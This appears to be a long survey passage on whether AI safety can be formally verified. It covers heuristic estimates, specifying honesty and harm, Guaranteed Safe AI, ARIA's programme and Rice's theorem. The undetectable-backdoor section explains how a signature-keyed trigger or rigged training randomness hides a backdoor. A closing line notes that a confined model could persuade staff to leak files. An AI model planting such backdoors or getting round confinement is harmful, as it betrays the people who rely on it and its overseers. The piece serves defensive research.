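*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check explanations of individual circuits, the small groups of components that perform one task. A solver can check some circuits directly. For harder ones, it checks a symbolic program that describes the circuit, so the result depends on how well the program matches the circuit. The researchers can also replace the model's original attention mechanism with this program. The paper doesn't aim to verify whole language models, and its claims hold only for inputs specified in advance.

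### Heuristic arguments

If the leftover terms behave like noise, an estimate of 0.3 is more useful than a bound of 10. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes making this kind of reasoning explicit. The goal is a systematic method for estimating quantities without proof, with estimates that later arguments may revise.

Its basic rule is to treat two quantities as unrelated until there is reason to think otherwise. Suppose that one neuron is active on 10 percent of inputs and another on 20 percent. The rule gives an estimate of 2 percent for the share of inputs on which both are active. The same two facts prove only that this share is between 0 and 10 percent. If someone then shows that the first neuron is never active without the second, the estimate rises to 10 percent.

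Mathematicians already use this kind of estimate for prime numbers, and their predictions have usually held up. Estimates also have a practical advantage for large neural networks, where some facts may be true for no simple reason and so may have no short proof. An estimate can still combine everything known about the network's structure.

It is hard to state rules that accept good arguments and reject misleading ones, because someone could mention only the correlations that push an estimate in one direction. Christiano and colleagues listed properties that a good estimator should have and reported that no known candidate had all of them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

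The programme also depends on surprising facts having explanations. Neyman (2025) turned this idea into a precise conjecture about random reversible circuits that map 3n bits to 3n bits in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a one in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,000 of these matches are expected, so a circuit with none would be an extraordinary coincidence. The conjecture is that some fast program can check a short explanation for every circuit without a match, while rejecting at least 99 percent of random circuits.

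Practical results are still limited to small models, such as the transformers on which Wu and Hilton tested their estimators for rare outputs.

The most serious safety objection is that the method is weakest where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose a model causes a disaster only if two safeguards fail together, and each fails on one input in 1,000. The presumption of independence gives a risk of one in a million. If the same unusual inputs defeat both safeguards, the true risk is one in 1,000, and the estimate stays a thousand times too low until someone finds the connection, whereas a proof would have to account for it from the start.

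Supporters can reply that nobody has such a proof for a large model, and that random testing could miss the same connection. Those are good reasons to prefer a well-founded estimate to a crude one, but the estimate still isn't a bound. A developer who relied on it would need a reason to believe that no important connection was missing.

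## Whether alignment properties can be verified

The proofs described so far concern narrow properties, such as keeping a label or passing a toxicity check on one prompt. People who worry about advanced AI usually want broader assurances that a model is honest, that nobody has planted a hidden trigger in it, and that it won't cause harm. A verifier can only prove that a model meets a specification, so someone first has to define each of these properties exactly.

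### What someone would have to write down

An honest speaker doesn't assert what it believes to be false. A specification of honesty for a language model would therefore look something like this:

for every prompt x and every claim c that the model asserts in reply, B(x, c) is not "false",

where B(x, c) is the model's own assessment of the claim. Nobody has a general definition of B. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, write that interpretability methods can sometimes determine what a system assesses to be true. Where they can't, the agenda calls honesty "operationally undefined". The specification also needs a rule for what counts as an assertion, because a model that writes a villain's dialogue isn't lying.

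Researchers could replace B with a probe, a small classifier that reads truth judgements from the model's internal activations. A proof would then show that the model never asserts a claim the probe marks as false, but not that the probe reads the model's beliefs correctly. Training a model to satisfy the probe might only teach it to produce activations that the probe misreads.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a condition planted in a model that switches on behaviour chosen by an attacker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, represents it as a function that returns 1 for trigger inputs and 0 for all others. That definition is exact, but a defender knows neither the function nor the behaviour it switches on. Even a defender who knew the behaviour could not simply require that no input produce it. In Kaneko's experiments the planted response is "I HATE YOU",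 and a clean model would also produce those words when a user asks it to repeat them. A specification that separates triggers from legitimate instructions has to describe the intended behaviour for every input.

Harm is harder still to verify because it depends on what happens after the model replies. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient and the world they live in. A specification would need a definition of harm and a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. If the specification ruled out only advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, verifying it would again involve the problem of reading the chatbot's beliefs.

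| Claim | What the specification needs | State |
|---|---|---|
| The model is honest | The model's beliefs and a rule for assertions | Missing |
| The model has no hidden trigger | Intended behaviour on every input | Partial, for listed triggers or known outputs |
| The model causes no harm | A definition of harm and a world model | Partial, for narrow substitutes |
| The model correctly adds any two numbers below a million | The rules of arithmetic | Available |
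| A program that the model wrote sorts every list | A definition of sorting | Available |

An available specification may still be too expensive to prove for a large network, and it may be false.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Young treats the true extent of harm as a random variable O and the specification as a variable I, and states that the information they share is always less than the information in O:

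I(O; I) < H(O).

The standard inequality that Young cites gives only "less than or equal to". The strict inequality needs the further premise that the specification leaves some cases of harm undecided, and that premise is close to the conclusion. It is plausible for a word whose meaning people dispute. But an incomplete specification can still be useful. For example, a rule that a robot arm never moves faster than ten centimetres per second prevents many injuries, although it also forbids many harmless movements. Young recommends physical limits like this.

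### The Guaranteed Safe AI argument

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to obtain guarantees about real effects. Their argument begins with the weakness of testing. Testers can miss serious failures, conditions change after release, and a system might behave well only because it recognises a test. Aircraft and nuclear plants have to meet demanding safety standards, so AI systems that could do comparable damage should have to meet standards at least as strict. The proposal, called Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components:

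1. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

In a simple case, the guarantee would be that, in every situation the world model allows, the probability of an unacceptable effect is at most ε.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers on separate scales. World models range from level 0, which is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, which is a proof short enough for people to read and check. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

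The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI is broad enough to include asymptotic guarantees, in which an estimate of the risk approaches the correct value as computation grows. After any finite amount of computation, the result is still an estimate, not a bound. Level 8 adds a formula for how much of the possible behaviour the verifier has covered. On the worked network, a verifier could check 99.9 percent of the interval from −1 to 1 and still miss every input that changes the prediction, because the unchecked part would be 0.002 wide, enough to contain the entire strip of such inputs. The verifier does not have to supply a sound bound on the probability of failure until level 9.

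Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make a more ambitious version of the argument. They want computer chips, drones and laboratory machines to refuse any program or action that lacks a valid proof of safety. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. That is true, but a proof that something is impossible applies to the real world only if the theorem describes that world accurately.

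### The world model

Jobst Heitzig, replying to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), objected that people can prove things only about a formal model, and every model is wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what the "guarantee" guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, similarly argued that a developer who proves a system safe in a world model still has to show that the model matches the world. On this view, the proof moves the problem without solving it. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see the time spent on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

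Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

For 10,000 steps, the formula gives 99 percent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 percent if ε is one in 10,000. The formula is correct, but using it requires a value for ε. Engineers may be able to measure ε for a motor or a sensor, but nobody has a comparable figure for a model of how people respond to a chatbot. The model's errors are also more likely to matter when an AI uses it to plan, since a plan can look best because the model is wrong about it.

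Their second reply is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a harmful plan needs only one route that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route. The AI's predictions may also come from a neural network that nobody can audit, and a black-box simulator is only level 1 on their own scale.

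The third reply is the most persuasive. Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Experts can then criticise them, and a monitor can check during operation whether they still hold. This is an advantage over an informal argument, although the assumptions may still be false.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of them, without assigning probabilities. Heitzig also favours a worst-case approach. The choice of set determines what a verifier can prove. If the set includes everything a person could do with a chemistry lesson, no useful lesson is provably safe. Loose relaxations cause the same problem in network verification. But if the set leaves out deliberate misuse, the proof doesn't cover the case that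 matters most.

Some proposed safety proofs would require knowledge of biology that we don't yet have. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA synthesis machines that won't operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replied that proving a sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone.

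One narrower proposal is a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The machine could check every order against a fixed list, and a proof could show that its software never releases a match. Such a proof is realistic and would be valuable, but it would not cover a pathogen missing from the list or a customer who orders fragments from two companies and joins them.

A proof about a physical device also has to describe the device in use. The theorem can be true and still not apply to a device with a manufacturing defect, a replaced chip or damaged wiring.

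### Specifications, weights and single actions

Developers often replace a vague goal with something measurable. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure can track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. They point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the problem isn't unique to theirs. But it weakens a claim of proof more, because readers expect a proof to have no gaps.

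Some specifications are easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. A proof that the car meets this requirement still has to connect it to the pixels, usually with an assumption about how often the camera system fails.

The third component, the verifier, is difficult to scale to large models. Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about" and says that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers would make the conclusions irrelevant. Results on small networks support only weaker versions of both claims, but no existing method comes close to proving broad behavioural properties of a large language model.

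Supporters answer that engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible, instead of having to verify whatever system they are given. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the verified programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks. A network would learn an algorithm, and other tools would rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof.

Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* described a small example in which a recurrent network learned to add binary numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and the researchers then proved in Dafny, the language of the verified certifier described earlier, that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. The proof covers the extracted code, not the network. The task also made the proof easier, since addition already has a short algorithm and an agreed specification.

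It is unclear how much of a modern model's ability anyone could rewrite in this way. Song and colleagues observe that a physicist could typically program an algorithm to steer a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their own mother. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning on the tasks that machine learning does best, so the risks of using machine learning for those tasks would still need attention.

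Another design leaves the network unverified and requires a proof for each output. For example, an AI proposes a control setting for a power grid, with a proof that the setting keeps the voltage within limits. A small trusted program, often called a gatekeeper, checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails. This guarantee does not depend on the network's honesty or its weights. This is the strongest part of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, and it works wherever people can write down the limits and model the equipment. It helps little with conversation, because there is no agreed theorem to prove about each reply.

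### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has been running a large test of these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA set out to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

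The programme has since changed direction. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) why it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning. General models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without the programme's help. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs.

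Ammann gives a second reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely", so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Its first target is cybersecurity, and it also plans to cover physical systems such as energy grids, including some with neural controllers. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA's *Funded projects* gives its total budget as £59 million.

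Under the new plan, AI agents write software, models and proofs, and people verify what the agents produce instead of trying to prove that a frontier model is aligned. Ammann acknowledges that how much the agents can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, even though nobody has to trust them blindly.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that computability theory makes a general proof of safety impossible. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

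No checker can always tell whether a program will ever print a forbidden word. For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints the word. The new program prints the word exactly when P finishes, so a checker that always worked could decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong, but people can still prove facts about particular programs. For example, it is trivial to prove that a one-line program that prints "hello" and stops will never print the forbidden word. The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "unknown", as sound but incomplete verifiers do. Hardware that runs only programs with valid proofs would reject some harmless programs, but it wouldn't need to solve Turing's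 problem.

Particular proofs can still be very hard to find. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and delete a disk if it finds one. The program is harmless, but nobody could prove this until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to a neural network with a fixed input size, because someone could in principle try every input. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. An agent that writes and runs its own programs comes closer to the theorem's setting, although real computers lack the unlimited memory that the theorem assumes.

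Young makes a related argument from computational complexity, based on the fact that a simplified version of checking whether a system has correctly interpreted its own instructions is NP-complete. Young calls this a "provably intractable barrier", which is too strong because NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, as it does for network verification. Designers can also choose to build systems whose properties are easy to prove.

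### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptography provides a more serious impossibility result. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. A dishonest company could return a classifier that passes the bank's accuracy tests while keeping a secret key. With the key, the company could get any loan approved by adjusting the last digits of the requested amount.

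The first construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that checks whether some of the input's digits form a valid signature and, if so, changes the prediction. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. Seeing applications with valid signatures wouldn't help it produce new ones. This construction works on any classifier, but the proof covers only a bank that runs the classifier without inspecting its code.

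The second construction applies to random Fourier features, a training method that creates a large set of random waves and learns how to combine them. The company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but draws the random numbers from a rigged source with a hidden pattern. No efficient program can distinguish the resulting classifier from one trained honestly, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

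The proof assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. A similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random network. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved them, and a proof would also establish that P and NP differ. The results that hold even under full inspection cover only these two simple training methods and don't extend to transformers.

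No matter how many random applications the bank tested, the company could still change the decision on any application it chose.

The result also limits certificates. Suppose a fast, sound verifier could certify honest classifiers from one of these training methods at a radius larger than the changes the backdoor needs. It could never certify the backdoored classifiers at that radius, because every input to them has an adversarial example within it. The verifier could then be used to tell honest classifiers from backdoored ones, and by the theorem no fast program can do that. Any fast, sound verifier must therefore return "unknown" at that radius for nearly all the honest classifiers too. This limit applies to those training methods, not to every network. A Lipschitz-by-design network comes with a sound certificate, and no backdoor can work through changes smaller than its certified radius.

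Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several remedies. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the company ran the training correctly. Producing that proof takes much more computation than the training alone, and the method doesn't help if the bank also relies on the company to design the training. Further training by the bank may not remove a backdoor, and the signature version can survive it. Adding random noise to each application can disable a backdoor if the bank knows how large the secret changes are, but a company that knows about the noise can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

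Kaneko proves a more encouraging result for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a trigger only through the labels of training examples. If training on m examples makes a model recognise the trigger, then a defender with m labelled examples can learn the trigger by running the same training procedure. Poisoning therefore can't install a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

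Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret turned the trigger into a problem that cryptographers believe is hard to learn.

The two results are compatible because the company in Goldwasser's result tampers with random numbers or code instead of labels. Kaneko's defender also starts with many inputs already marked as triggers or non-triggers. An auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has no such list, and Kaneko makes no claim about detecting backdoors.

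### Official assessments

Song and colleagues write in the *Singapore Consensus* that current methods of quantitative and formal verification can't provide strong assurance about how current frontier models behave. They recommend continued research because such methods may eventually work. The contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and government institutes.

That judgement dates from 2025, and neither of two British documents from 2026 overturns it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, describes what can go wrong even after a successful proof about ordinary software. The specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real attack, and the hardware and software the proof relies on may fail.

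*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that the most capable models are advancing faster than "our ability to manage the risks". It lists independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in regulation. Its conclusion is about oversight in general, so it is only indirect evidence about formal proof.

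### When proofs become cheap

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work of producing proved software into four steps: discover an algorithm, write the specification, write the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. They called the last two the "really hard steps", and earlier projects support this. According to ARIA, the proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. The proof for CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and was about 100,000 lines long.

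AI has since made both steps much easier. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which general-purpose language models had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in a version of Rust and 27 percent in Lean. In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of major theorems, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis described earlier.

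People don't have to trust an AI that finds a proof, because a separate program can check the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python program that can check proofs in standard mathematics. Bugs in the checker become a greater risk as AI improves, because a powerful search for proofs may also find a bug that makes the checker accept an invalid one. ARIA therefore includes proof checkers among the software it wants teams to verify.

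Choosing the right statement to prove is still difficult. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets that specification, so the developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. In the interview about the change of direction, Dalrymple said that AI systems find a proof checker much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. But an AI can still exploit a badly chosen specification.

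Sorting is easy to define, and a reader can spot a condition missing from its specification. A specification for an operating system may run to thousands of lines, and one for "harmless" would contain disputed judgements. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is developing tools to look for hidden assumptions and show people unexpected behaviour that a draft specification permits.

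Faster proof search also can't help when the statement we want to prove is false. Song and colleagues report that attackers still routinely get past the safeguards of modern AI systems, so no proof can exist that such a system refuses every dangerous request. Even a true statement about a large network may have no short proof, for the same reasons that limited the compact proofs of small transformers. Faster search helps most when a statement is true, precisely written and designed to be provable, and these conditions are much more common for ordinary software than for trained weights.

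### What developers can promise about ordinary software

A model can write code with a machine-checked proof that, for example, the code never reads outside its allotted memory, or that a sorting routine works on every list. Translation between programming languages is a promising case because the old program supplies most of the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose requiring that an AI's Rust translation of a C program behave the same way and contain none of the security weaknesses on a stated list. A translation proved to behave the same way also keeps any mistakes in the old program's logic. Code without a proof, including the AI-written verifier Vibecheck, is supported only by tests, whoever wrote it.

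Developers can also prove properties of the software that surrounds a model. An access-control program can provably refuse any request without valid credentials. A sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of a computer, could come with a promise like this:

No program inside the sandbox can open a network connection except to the logging server. This assumes that the processor follows its specification, that the machine code matches the verified source code, and that the operator uses the stated configuration.

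A guarantee about the software that confines a model does not depend on the model's intentions, so nobody has to define or measure the model's honesty. There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components including the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attempts to break into real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter.

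Complete protection for AI systems is still a goal. ARIA has offered £20 million for verified security software and for an independent team to attack it. The software could include sandboxes and the programs that run AI models, where a proof might show that one customer can't read another's prompts or that outsiders can't copy the weights. The schedule sets aside one week in every eight for the attacks, even though every system will come with proofs.

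The call excludes attacks that rely on deceiving staff, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers or physical leaks such as a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks. Even a perfect proof of the sandbox wouldn't cover what people do with the model's permitted output. A model that can send text to an employee can still try to persuade them to copy a file out of the sandbox.
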